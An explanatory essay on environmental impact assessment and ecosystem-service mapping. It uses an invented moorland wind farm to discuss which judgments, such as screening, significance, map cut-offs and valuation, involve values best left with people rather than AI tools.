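# Which Decisions in Environmental Assessment Should Stay with People Rather Than AI

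## What an environmental assessment decides and where AI is used

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) predicts a project's effects before anyone approves it. The United States introduced it with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970 and requires federal agencies to examine environmental effects before acting. Most other countries now have similar laws. An assessment informs a decision but does not dictate it. Under NEPA, for example, an agency may approve a project that does serious damage if it has examined the damage first. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work, from recognising habitats in satellite images to drafting chapters of the report. Whether AI should also make any of the decisions depends on what they are, and an assessment involves many besides whether to approve the project.

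### One project from screening to monitoring

In an invented example, a company wants to build thirty wind turbines on a moor. Deep peat covers the moor, and curlews breed there. Farmers graze sheep on it under common rights, a spring at the moor's edge supplies a village with water, and the villagers walk across the moor to a ruined chapel once a year.

A public authority begins with screening, which means deciding whether the project needs an assessment, and at what level. For wind farms, European Union law has each member state either set a threshold or examine projects case by case. In the United States, the federal agency in charge chooses among a full environmental impact statement, a shorter study and an exemption. Part of screening is looking up a rule, but the rest is predicting the project's effects from very little information, because nobody has surveyed the site yet. If the authority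 wrongly decides that no assessment is needed, the inquiry ends.

The next step is scoping, which sets the effects, places and alternatives the assessment will examine. The company's consultants usually propose a list, and the authority confirms or amends it, often after hearing from the agencies for water, nature and heritage. Anything left off the list will probably be missing from every later document, as the chapel walk would be if the list omitted it, and nobody will test the village spring if the list stops at the edge of the moor.

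Ecologists whom the company hires then carry out the baseline study, a description of the moor as it is. They decide how many seasons to count birds, where to probe the peat and which gaps in the record they can live with. The consultants go on to predict what the turbines will do. For birds that fly into the blades, a common calculation has the form

deaths per year = N × p × (1 − a)

where N is the number of flights that would cross the blades' path in a year if the birds took no notice of the turbines, p is the chance that a blade strikes a bird on one such crossing, and a is the share of birds that steer clear. With 2,000 flights, a one-in-ten chance of a strike and an avoidance rate of 98 per cent, the answer is four dead curlews a year. With an avoidance rate of 99 per cent it is two. One percentage point in a quantity that is hard to observe halves the predicted harm.

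Significance is the judgment that a predicted effect matters enough to require action or to count against approval. The consultants grade each effect in their report, and the authority accepts the grade or replaces it. Losing four curlews a year is a small loss to a national population of tens of thousands, but it could eliminate the twenty pairs on this moor. The formula doesn't determine which comparison to use.

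During consultation the authority publishes the report and invites comments. Officials decide who counts as affected, how long people have to reply and which comments need an answer. In a participatory process, affected people not only supply data but also help to frame, judge or decide a question. An elected council, a minister or an agency official then approves or refuses the project, often with conditions such as fewer turbines or no construction in the breeding season. Whoever decides has to defend the decision in public and sometimes in court. Once the turbines are running, the operator monitors their effects, for example by searching the ground for dead birds, and the authority decides whether to order a shutdown if many birds are dying.

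In much of the world, the applicant pays the consultants, who make most of the decisions in the middle of this procedure. The authority can see their results more easily than the choices behind them. Authorities therefore delegated judgments to consultants before AI was used in this field, and a consultant who gives a task to software is often passing on one of those judgments.

### What an ecosystem-service assessment adds

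An EIA could list every plant on the moor without identifying the people who drink its water. An ecosystem service is a benefit people get from an ecosystem, such as clean water, pollination or a place to worship. An ecosystem-service assessment is a study that maps, measures or values these services to inform a decision. *Framework for Integrated Ecosystem Assessment (FIEA)* (Lange, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provisioning services such as food and water, regulating services such as pest control and a stable climate, and cultural services such as recreation. The assessor traces how the ecosystem's condition affects people through a series of steps, which specialists call a cascade. The state of the peat determines how much water it holds back, the stored water feeds the spring, the villagers benefit from the spring, and the benefit has a value. If access roads would drain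 the peat, the assessor can follow these steps to identify who would be harmed.

Measurement is only part of an environmental assessment. Lange and colleagues divide the work into six phases (frame, scope, design, assess, share and act). The scheme came out of a European consortium of 50 organisations, which tried it out in 15 real decision cases. They also report that such assessments often fail to influence decisions, partly because unequal power among the people involved shapes whose knowledge and values an assessment represents.

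"Value" has three senses here. Instrumental value is nature's usefulness to people. If the spring failed, for example, the village would have to buy its water elsewhere. Intrinsic value is the value nature has for its own sake, so the curlews would matter even if nobody heard them. Relational value lies in people's relationship with nature. The chapel walk connects the villagers to this particular moor, and a path of the same length on another hill would not replace it.

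Only some of this has a price. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994), in *The worth of a songbird*, note that a songbird's cash value was easy to establish when collectors bought wild birds, dead or alive, in regular markets. The survival of a species is a different good, and in their view a price measures only the aspect of value that buyers and sellers express. The frameworks that assessors use have nonetheless favoured use and monetary value. Buitendijk, Cahillane and colleagues, in *Valuing plurality*, note that a spiritual connection or a sense of place often has no monetary equivalent, yet assessors still map cultural services through tourism figures or people's willingness to pay. The *Assessment Report on the Diverse Values and Valuation of Nature*, from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), similarly finds that economic and political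 decisions have mostly favoured market-based instrumental values. This matters for AI because software that ranks turbine layouts needs a number for every effect it takes into account. One can be found for the spring, but somebody has to invent one for the chapel walk or leave the walk out.

### Missing knowledge and conflicting aims

Two people who disagree about the moor may both lack knowledge, or they may want different things. Disagreement about the avoidance rate of curlews comes from a lack of knowledge. A few seasons of observation at existing wind farms would narrow the range, and a person who had argued for 98 per cent could change her mind without giving up anything she cares about. But even if everyone accepts the figure of four deaths a year, one resident may think the electricity is worth it while another does not, and further counting will not resolve their disagreement. This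 is a value-contested question, which is one that informed people disagree on because they want different things, even when they accept the same facts.

A question can also be governance-sensitive, which means its answer allocates rights, burdens or authority, so it matters who answers it. The company and the villagers might agree that the turbines should stop after the sixth dead curlew in a year. The villagers would still have good reason to object if the company alone counted the dead birds, however accurate its cameras were.

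Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of why technical methods disappoint in such matters. In 1973 they divided problems into tame and wicked ones. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle, has an agreed formulation and a test that shows whether someone has solved it. A wicked problem has neither. Any description of it favours some answers over others, there is no clear point at which the work is finished, and every serious attempt changes the situation permanently, so planners cannot practise first. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and planetary problems, classes orienting a wind farm's turbines to maximise their combined energy output as a tame problem, because the objective is clear and anyone can measure the output. Whether to build the farm on a particular moor at all is a wicked problem.

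In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz (1993) describe issues in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They plot uncertainty against the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, applied science suffices, and standard routines such as measuring the depth of the peat give an answer that any competent person could reproduce. At middling levels the job calls for professional judgment, and two competent ecologists may produce different collision estimates. Where either is high, the job calls for what they term post-normal science, in which an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue must check the quality of the evidence. Their evidence that laypeople can do this includes Lyme disease, where local citizens were the first to find a pattern in the vague symptoms of an unknown illness. To the objection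 that local people may lack theory and have interests of their own, they reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they do not notice. The reply is fair, but it does not settle who belongs to the community or how much weight its members should have. Ravetz (2007) later called the theory close to obsolete and in need of renewal, and described the extended peer community as an essentially political idea whose legitimacy still had to be established.

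Distinguishing missing knowledge from conflicting aims helps in dividing work between people and machines. Pérez-Ortiz separates the two in a grid with four classes of problem: tame, knowledge-deficient, value-contested and wicked. She would leave tame problems to standard AI methods. Where knowledge is short, she asks for foresight and for answers that hold up across many possible futures. Where values conflict, she recommends a Pareto-style evaluation, which discards an option if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. On the moor, software could remove each layout that kills more curlews and yields less electricity than some other layout. Among the remaining layouts, those that yield more electricity also kill more curlews, so someone still has to choose between them.

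Funtowicz and Ravetz would distrust the grid, because they argue that nobody can realistically separate facts from values in post-normal science. Their discussion of the burden of proof supports this. A regulator may treat a process as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or as dangerous until someone proves it safe. If three seasons of searching turn up no dead curlew, the two rules lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and the choice between them is often hidden in a technical guideline. The distinction between facts and values still holds, since more data resolves some disputes and not others. But it applies better to single questions than to whole stages of an assessment, and even a question that looks purely technical may involve a choice about the burden of proof.

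### Three kinds of AI, and where practitioners use them

"AI" covers quite different tools in this field. One of them is machine learning, which means methods that learn a rule from examples. An ecologist labels some thousands of photographs as "curlew", "sheep" or "nothing", a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and the finished model then sorts photographs that nobody has labelled. The ecologist can measure how often the model is wrong by testing it on labelled photographs that were not used in training. *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment*, a review of the field by Bond and Dusík (2025), cites work of this kind on camera traps, land cover and vegetation, along with a seabird study whose title refers to 21,000 birds in four and a half hours. Such tools suit the baseline study and monitoring, where the question often has an answer that can be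 checked, but the uses of that answer can still be contentious. Pérez-Ortiz warns that automated biodiversity monitoring can alter land use, enforcement and surveillance. For example, a camera that counts curlews on a moor also records the people who walk there.

A semantic modelling platform works on data and models made by other people. Its builders give each dataset and model a machine-readable description of what it represents, such as rainfall, slope or demand for water. When a user asks for a map of one service in one valley, the software uses those descriptions to find compatible components and runs them as a chain. The best-known example is ARIES (Artificial Intelligence for Ecosystem Services), which Ferdinando Villa and colleagues presented in 2009. The main risk is that a model from another landscape can fit the description and still misrepresent the moor.

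A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents. It produces its answer piece by piece, each time estimating what text is likely to follow, and a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. Almost every part of an assessment consists of writing, so an LLM can contribute to almost all of it. Old assessment reports are an obvious source of material for an LLM, but they seldom show whether their predictions were right. Bond and Dusík quote two specialists in social impact assessment, Fitzgerald and Taylor, on how few public studies go back to a finished project to see what its impacts were. An LLM trained on thousands of predictions has therefore been trained on few of the outcomes.

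It is hard to say how much of this has reached ordinary practice. Bond and Dusík searched the Scopus database on 14 November 2025 for works that mention both EIA and artificial intelligence. They found 237, the earliest from 1990, including 41 from 2024 and 59 from 2025 up to that date. Those figures measure researchers' interest, so to learn about practice, Bond and Dusík also surveyed specialists between 6 August and 22 September 2025. They received 20 replies. Eight came from a working group on digital tools that links development banks and United Nations agencies, seven from people who had attended the 2025 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment, four from people who had helped write that association's principles for using AI, and one from an anonymous respondent.

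AI had been adopted most widely in screening. It also came into use relatively early for synthesizing conclusions, and elsewhere in the paper Bond and Dusík group drafting and verifying content with screening. Only one respondent said that AI was "always applied" at any stage, and she works at a consultancy whose declared mission is to bring AI into the field. Nearly all the "often applied" answers came from the working group of banks and agencies.

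The twenty respondents cannot represent the profession, because the researchers approached them for their involvement with AI and they chose whether to answer. They would probably report more use than their colleagues, so the near absence of "always" among their answers suggests that routine use was rare in the autumn of 2025. The ranking of the stages is less certain. Development banks screen projects under their own lending rules, so their answers may be a poor guide to practice at a planning authority that applies a statute. According to a presentation that Bond and Dusík cite, the engineering consultancy AECOM used AI to save time and improve consistency, and the AI flagged inconsistencies in reports without correcting them.

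Even so, the two stages that stand out in the survey both involve more than clerical work. Screening can prevent an inquiry from starting. Bond and Dusík see synthesis as safer because the software works from evidence that people have gathered in the traditional way. This helps keep the facts in the summary accurate, but it does less to ensure that they are selected and ordered fairly. A busy council will read a conclusion as a case for approval if it opens with the tonnes of carbon saved and mentions the spring only in its last paragraph, even if it contains no errors.

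The respondents expected specialists to turn from "originators" of text into "checkers" of it. This makes automation bias a practical concern for the whole procedure. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The respondents hoped AI would make the authorities' reviews faster and more consistent, and give the authorities some independence from the consultants whose reports they receive. Some also feared that authorities under pressure to work faster would hand the review over to AI entirely.

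## Mapping and modelling ecosystem services

Most maps of ecosystem services start from a map of soil or land cover. Surveyors used to make those maps by walking the ground or tracing features on aerial photographs, but machine learning now does much of this work. How far an assessor can rely on the resulting map depends on where the field data came from, how the mapmakers tested it, and several choices that no test can settle.

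### From field samples to a map of peat

The England Peat Map, published in May 2025, shows how the process works. The UK's environment ministry, Defra, commissioned it from Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, because the existing national maps were out of date, lacked detail and did not show peat depth. Kratz, Webb and colleagues (2025) judged in *England Peat Map Project Final Report* that a purely field-based survey would be too expensive, and there were too few surveyors to finish one in the three years available. The team therefore surveyed a sample of the country and used models to predict the rest.

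The team began with records that restoration projects, landowners and conservation bodies already held. These covered only a small, clustered part of the peatland, so the team commissioned new surveys from 2022 to 2024 where it needed data most. Surveyors recorded soil, peat depth and vegetation in ten-metre squares. Natural England's *A new peat map for England* (2025) reports over 300,000 training data points.

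The team then assembled data covering the whole country, including satellite images, geology, historic land use and laser measurements of the ground's shape. A machine-learning model compared the field records with these data and gave every ten-metre square in England a probability of having peaty soil. *England Peat Map User Guide* (Hunt, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines peaty soil as soil at least 10 cm thick with an organic content of 20 per cent or more. The published map shows peat wherever the probability reaches 40 per cent, except in patches of fewer than three adjacent squares, which the team removed.

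The result is 11,047 square kilometres of mapped peaty soil and the first published national map of peat depth. Natural England's *AI4Peat* (2025) describes a companion project that used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) to find drains, gullies and eroded peat edges in aerial photographs of the English uplands. Finding these features had required field visits or tracing by hand. The finished layers show individual drains at 12.5 cm resolution. No realistic number of surveyors could have produced this in the time, but the models depended on people who had dug into the soil and on the hundreds of landowners who let them.

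Some developers are trying to reduce the fieldwork a map needs. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) describes a model that condenses satellite and other observations into one general set of numbers for each place and year. A mapmaker can combine these numbers with a small set of field labels. In the developers' own tests, the model was the only approach that consistently outperformed the others across a varied set of mapping tasks. Mapmakers can use it to get by with fewer labels, but they still have to get those labels from somewhere.

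### From land cover to a service

A map of peat or meadow does not yet show a service. To estimate how much water the land holds back, the assessor needs a second model. One widely used method comes from the US Department of Agriculture. It gives each combination of soil and land cover a "curve number" CN of up to 100, and for a storm that drops P millimetres of rain it predicts the runoff Q, also in millimetres:

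S = 25,400 / CN − 254

Q = (P − 0.2 × S)² / (P + 0.8 × S)

Here S is the most water the ground can hold back once runoff begins, and the formula applies when P is larger than 0.2 × S. On a fairly slow-draining soil, the standard tables give a curve number of 71 for meadow and 85 for a row crop in good condition. In a 60 mm storm, the meadow sheds about 11 mm and the crop about 27 mm. If the land-cover model mistakes the meadow for a crop, the predicted runoff more than doubles, and nothing in the runoff model will reveal the mistake. The department devised the method for farmland, so applying it to deep peat would introduce another error, which a better land-cover map would not remove.

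ARIES, the semantic modelling platform introduced above, is meant to automate the choice of a suitable second model. Its name now stands for Artificial Intelligence for Environment and Sustainability. *Interoperability for ecosystem service assessments*, by Bagstad, Balbi and colleagues, several of whom develop the platform, explains how it chooses. Contributors describe each dataset or model in the shared vocabulary and can state the conditions in which it is fit for use. The software then selects components whose conditions match the region. It also converts units and map grids and reports where each component came from. It makes the selection by logical inference from written rules. The components can include machine-learning models, but the selection does not require them.

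Bagstad and colleagues illustrate the rules with soil erosion. By default the software would use a standard equation for erosion by rain. For a tropical region it would estimate the effect of vegetation from satellite measurements of greenness instead of a global table. For mountain slopes steeper than 18 per cent it would bring in a landslide model, and for arid climates a model of wind erosion. They contrast these rules with modellers' habit of using whichever model they know best.

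The vocabulary can also prevent a false comparison. Two global models both report "pollination", but one gives the share of cropland that could receive pollination and the other gives the share of farmland whose pollination needs are met. ARIES labels the first "potential" and the second "realized", so the software can distinguish them even where a hurried reader might not. Such consistency matters to official statisticians. The United Nations Statistics Division worked with the ARIES team on an application that helps countries compile ecosystem accounts, which record nature alongside economic statistics.

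A component can still match its description but misrepresent the moor. Bagstad and colleagues acknowledge that badly defined terms would produce bad results, and they call for more research on how to describe the conditions in which a model is fit for use. They also expect studies based on one community's knowledge and values to be hard to reuse elsewhere, which is one way local knowledge gets left out of maps.

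### What an accuracy figure measures

Mapmakers, too, usually test a model on examples they held back from training. For the peat map, Natural England reports an overall accuracy of over 95 per cent for the extent of peaty soil and 94 per cent for vegetation and land cover. These are good results, but overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness when the mapped feature is rare. Peaty soil covers about 8.5 per cent of England, so a map showing no peat would be correct for more than 91 per cent of the country. The 95 and 91 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the survey points are not spread evenly over England.

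Suppose a tester checks 1,000 squares, of which 100 have peat. The map marks 90 squares as peat, and 70 of them have it. It therefore misses 30 squares of peat and wrongly marks 20 others, so its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. But its recall, the share of peat squares that it marks, is only 70 per cent. Its precision, the share of marked squares that have peat, is 78 per cent. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting precision and recall for this reason in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*.

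The location of the test points matters as much as the choice of measure. Nearby places tend to have similar soil, weather and vegetation. If a test square lies 200 metres from a training square on the same bog, a model can predict it correctly without having found any relationship that holds elsewhere. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how large this effect can be in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They trained a model to predict forest biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data, using inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. When they held back a random tenth of the data at a time for testing, the predictions accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in biomass (an R² of 0.53), with a typical error of 19 per cent.

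They then divided the data into 44 geographical clusters and tested the model on each cluster after training it on the others. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26 per cent, only slightly below the 27.7 per cent error from predicting the average biomass everywhere. R² was close to zero at locations more than 100 km from the nearest training data. A second model, given only each location's coordinates, did about as well as the first, so the satellite and climate data had apparently served mainly to identify each location.

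Separating the test points can also make a map look less accurate than it is. If field data cover a region evenly, most places on the map lie near a sample, so testing across large gaps is harder for the model than predicting those places. Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 and recommended testing with a probability sample, meaning new points drawn at random from the whole mapped area with known chances of selection.

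Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, extended the simulation behind that objection. They simulated forest biomass across part of the Amazon basin, so they knew the true value everywhere. They placed training points in four patterns: spread at random, missing from some areas, bunched in clusters, or confined to a region separate from the one to be mapped. For each pattern, they trained a model on 28 predictors, estimated its error in several ways, and compared the estimates with its true error over the whole map. They repeated this 100 times.

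Tests on randomly chosen points gave reliable estimates of the map's accuracy when the training points were spread at random, but overestimated it when they were clustered. Tests on separate blocks of land underestimated accuracy when the points were evenly spread. The researchers favour a method that matches the distances between test and training points to those between the training points and the places the model must predict on the actual map. It worked well for three of the four patterns of training points. When the model had to predict a separate region, every test based on the existing data overestimated accuracy, including the tests on separate blocks.

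*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) treats the results of random and spatial testing as bounds on a map's true performance. That is reasonable within a sampled area, but in an unsampled region the true performance may be worse than both. A map can still be useful when a stricter test shows larger errors. In *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon*, the typical error rose from 4.8 to 10.5 trees per square kilometre under spatial testing, but the model still explained about 60 per cent of the variation. The survey data for the English peat map are clustered, so readers of its 95 per cent figure should ask how far the test points lay from the training points.

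### Regions without field data

A model can fail in a new region because the region has conditions that were absent from the training data, such as a wetter climate or a different type of rock. It can also fail because the relationship between the conditions and what the model predicts is different there. For example, heather might be a good sign of deep peat in one region but grow on thin sandy soil in another.

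Software can detect unfamiliar conditions using a method called the area of applicability, which measures how much each place differs from the training data and excludes places that differ more than the test points did. Linnenbrink and colleagues found that accuracy estimates came closer to the truth when they applied only to the remaining places. The method cannot reliably detect a change in the relationship between the predictors and what is being mapped, because the predictors still look familiar. Only field data from the new region would reveal that problem, but the sample need not be large. If surveyors visit 100 randomly chosen points and find the map right at 85, its accuracy in that region probably lies between about 77 and 91 per cent.

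Field data are scarcest in many of the places where people depend most directly on nature. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people* finds that research using AI on ecosystem services concentrates on upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and sub-Saharan Africa are among the less studied places, although they are exceptionally rich in species and home to the most people who live directly from ecosystems. Only around half of the predictive models in the field include a measure of uncertainty. The chapter is part of a larger review, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the review and employs two of its co-authors, and the review is favourable to AI overall, but this gives no reason to doubt the gaps it reports.

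Maps of well-surveyed countries have gaps too. Hunt and colleagues report that the English peat map is weaker in the lowlands, where there are few measurements of peat thickness and little data on how past land use affected the soil. They expect the map to miss some known peat and to show peat with high confidence in places where there is none. The National Farmers' Union reports in *Accurate baseline data ‘essential’ for new peatland map* that it has raised errors with Defra, and it asks members how well the map represents their soils. Farmers may have a stake in the answer, but digging can settle whether a particular field has peat.

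### Choices that no accuracy test settles

An accurate map could still mislead decision-makers if it leaves something out, as an incomplete scoping list does. A map of the moor might show carbon storage, water retention and grazing, because data on all three are easy to find, but omit the chapel walk. Weighing the services against each other is a separate problem, but people will not weigh a service that the map omits.

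What counts as damage depends on the baseline year. Suppose farmers drained a third of the moor in 1970. The company would have to restore the moor if the baseline were 1960, but with a 2017 baseline the drained land would count as normal and the company would only have to avoid making it worse. The yearly layers that Brown and colleagues released start in 2017, so that year would be convenient for a mapmaker, but convenience is a poor reason to disregard earlier losses. Comparing maps of different ages does not solve this problem. The previous best estimate of England's peaty soil was 12,071 square kilometres, about 1,000 more than the new one. Kratz and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a loss, because the methods differ, and they consider the new models too uncertain to track real changes in the extent or depth of peat.

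The choice of spatial unit can make a small habitat disappear from a map. If an assessor treats 100 hectares as a single unit and labels it by its main cover, a ten-hectare wetland within it goes unrecorded. Dividing the land into ten equal units would show the wetland if it filled one of them. The peat map uses fine squares, but its smallest patch is 300 square metres, so it can omit a boggy spring the size of a tennis court. Its errors also partly cancel out over a county but not at a single site, so Hunt and colleagues call its predictions for individual sites indicative. The map is therefore a good basis for national peat policy but a poor one for siting a single turbine.

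Many such choices are hard to see because assessors take them for granted. Schröter, Crouzat and colleagues (2020) sorted them into twelve types in *Assumptions in ecosystem service assessments*, published in the journal *Ambio*. The table gives each type with an example from the moor.

| Area | Type of assumption | An assessor who makes it on the moor |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and ethics | Worldview: nature matters because it serves people | counts curlews only if somebody enjoys them |
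| | Preconception: ecosystems are good in themselves | records the benefits of the moor and omits its ticks |
| | Ontology: "ecosystem" and "service" are suitable terms | calls the chapel walk a cultural service, which no villager does |
| | Components: supply, use and demand are interchangeable | counts stored water that nobody drinks |
| Data and models | Representativeness: data from other places and times apply here | borrows a water-retention figure from another moor |
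| | Interactions: services are independent of each other | plans more drainage for grazing without checking the spring |
| | Expert judgement: experts can estimate the amount of a service | asks a panel to score recreation from 0 to 5 |
| | Validity: the indicator represents the service | measures recreation by the length of the footpaths |
| Valuation | Economic rationality: people have informed, stable preferences | expects a villager to know what a curlew is worth to her |
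| | Monetary valuation: money can approximate those preferences | asks what she would pay to keep the chapel walk |
| | Aggregation: values can be added across people, services and years | lets many small gains elsewhere cancel the loss of the spring |
| Use of results | Relevance: the assessment matters to the decision | supposes that the council will read it |

Fourteen researchers drew up the list in two half-day workshops. They checked it against 70 papers, the ten most cited from each year between 2010 and 2016, and found no new types. They added the assumption about terms after a comment in peer review. They did not measure how common each assumption is, and the papers predate most of the AI tools described here. The list is therefore a good guide to what an assessor should look for, but not to what assessors most often get wrong.

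More field data would help with some of the twelve, but it can't test the worldview in the first row. Schröter and colleagues propose field tests for representativeness, interactions between services and expert estimates. They also suggest recalculating results with different indicators and different ways of adding up values. If the ranking of two wind-farm layouts stays the same under all of them, the choice of method matters little. If the ranking changes, the result depends on the method, and someone still has to choose one.

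### Where to set the cut-off

Turning a map of probabilities into a map of wetland and dry land requires a cut-off. Suppose a model gives a parcel of land the probability p of being wetland, and an authority must decide whether to flag it for protection. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, meaning a flag on dry land. C_FN is the cost of a miss, meaning a wetland without a flag. A correct decision costs nothing. If the authority flags the parcel, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

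(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a wetland is as bad as a false alarm, the probability cut-off for classifying a parcel as wetland is 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A parcel with a probability of 0.3 is therefore dry land under the first cut-off and wetland under the second, even though the evidence is the same. The model supplies the probability, but the relative weight of the two errors has to come from elsewhere. A developer who loses a building site to a false alarm will weigh them differently from a village that loses its water to a miss.

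The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. About three in ten of the parcels that a model rates at 0.3 should turn out to be wetland. In a region without field data, nobody knows whether this is true, so even a carefully reasoned cut-off gives a false sense of precision.

The authority can also send a surveyor. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 9, and a visit that settles the matter as 0.2. For the parcel with a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 if the authority flags it and 2.7 if it doesn't, so a visit is the best option. A visit is also best for any other parcel with a probability between about 0.02 and 0.8. For a single project, a map is often most useful for showing where to send a surveyor.

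The peat map's cut-off of 40 per cent would follow from the rule if missing peat were 1.5 times as bad as marking it where there is none. The user guide gives no reason for the figure. Mapmakers often choose a cut-off for statistical reasons, such as balancing the two kinds of error, so perhaps nobody at Natural England weighed how bad the two errors are. But anyone who relies on the map to decide where to build accepts the 1.5 ratio, whether or not they know it.

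Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. To accept one, they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists would demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main case was research on the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which contained tumours. How they classified the doubtful slides affected the estimate of dioxin's danger before anyone had to accept a conclusion.

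Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to those who must act. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability is itself an act of acceptance. Jeffrey's proposal is still good practice for maps, within limits. The peat team publishes the probability for every square in England, so a planning authority can choose its own cut-off and defend it in public. The authority should choose before it sees which parcels change class, because choosing afterwards invites pressure from their owners. Ammar and colleagues advise setting performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results, so that the thresholds match the risk those people can tolerate.

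Douglas's argument implies that this division of labour still leaves some decisions with the modeller. Somebody chose to define peaty soil as at least 10 cm thick, and a surveyor who can't tell whether the soil is 9 or 10 cm thick has to record one or the other. Those records affect the probabilities before any authority sees them. The 40 per cent cut-off also limits the rest of the product, because the peat map gives depth, vegetation and drainage only for squares that reach it. A council that prefers a cut-off of 20 per cent can add squares to its map of peat, but it will have no depth, vegetation or drainage data for them.

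## Putting values on nature and weighing them against each other

A map may show that the peat feeds the spring and that the access roads would drain it. To compare that loss with the carbon emissions the turbines would prevent, an assessor needs a common scale, usually money. AI can now help estimate these values by analysing people's photographs and posts, predicting values for places nobody has studied, or answering valuation surveys itself.

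### How economists arrive at a figure

Market prices give the simplest estimate, but only for things that people can buy. If the spring failed and 150 households each had to spend £120 a year on water from elsewhere, an assessor could value the spring at £18,000 a year.

Economists use travel costs to value a place that people pay to reach but not to enter. Suppose residents of a nearby town each spend £5 per trip to the moor and make four trips a year, while residents of a more distant town spend £15 and make two. If people in both towns respond to cost in the same way, each person makes 5 − 0.2 × cost trips a year, which falls to zero at £25. The trips are worth more to the nearer residents than the £5 they cost, and the surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × (25 − 5) × 4, or £40 a year for each resident. The method counts only visitors, so it leaves out the moor's value to a pensioner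 who can no longer climb the hill but is glad that curlews breed there.

A survey can include her. *Investing in nature* (2025), a study of Tunisian forest services, explains the standard form, contingent valuation, in which the researcher describes a specific change in an ecosystem, sets up a hypothetical market for it and asks what people would pay. Many surveys ask for a yes-or-no vote at a stated cost and vary the cost between respondents. The cost at which half of them vote yes is the median willingness to pay. A choice experiment instead offers packages that differ in several features, such as the number of curlews, access to the chapel and the household's bill. The analyst estimates from people's choices how much each feature adds to a package's appeal. If one more pair of curlews adds 0.06 and each extra pound on the bill takes away 0.02, a pair is worth 0.06 / 0.02, or £3, to a household.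 Nobody pays anything in these surveys, so the stated values may differ from what people would really pay. All these methods give more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

In deliberative valuation, a group of perhaps fifteen residents meets several times, questions specialists and discusses what the county ought to pay to keep a chapel walk, or which plan the group prefers and why. The method reflects a doubt that people already know what price they would put on the walk, and part of its purpose is to let them change their minds. The group may finish without a figure. The samples are small, and confident speakers can dominate the discussion. Some organisers now use AI to summarise the discussions and look for common ground.

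Whichever method they choose, researchers seldom give the people concerned much part in the work. For its Values Assessment, IPBES reviewed more than 1,000 valuation studies, which Schaafsma, Ahn and colleagues call the largest review of academic valuation studies on nature to date. Only 2 per cent of the studies consulted stakeholders on the findings, and only 1 per cent involved them in every step of the valuation. IPBES (2022) also found that fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report any uptake in policy decisions. The review covers published research, so it does not show how often planning authorities consult people on their own valuations, and some researchers may have consulted people without reporting it. A villager who answers a survey supplies data, but somebody else chooses the question, the options and how to add up the answers. If software answered the survey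 instead, the villager would lose even that small part.

### Reading cultural services from photographs and posts

Photographs that walkers post online are cheap to collect, and many carry a date and a location. *Digital windows into nature's values*, by Ghermandi, Calcagni and colleagues, reviewed 218 studies that used social media to assess cultural services. The earliest studies mostly counted posts to estimate visitor numbers. Later ones analyse what the posts contain, and 41 per cent of the 218 automate that step. Some use commercial software that attaches labels such as "tree", "sky" or "hiking" to each picture, with a confidence level for each. Other researchers retrain an existing image model on photographs they have sorted by cultural service. For text, the most common method is a keyword search, which is fast but ignores context, so a search for "beautiful" would count a post complaining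 that the moor used to be beautiful.

Automation lets researchers analyse far more posts, typically about 25,000 per study compared with about 2,300 when people do the sorting. But a label describes what is in the picture, and the assessor still has to infer why it matters. Software can recognise a ruin in a photograph of the chapel, and the assessor can record "cultural heritage". Nothing in the picture shows that a villager's grandparents married there. Ghermandi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to distinguish experiences that users express from those that researchers infer. In some studies the researchers decided for themselves which landscapes were beautiful, and in 16 per cent of cases they gave no clear criteria for identifying a service.

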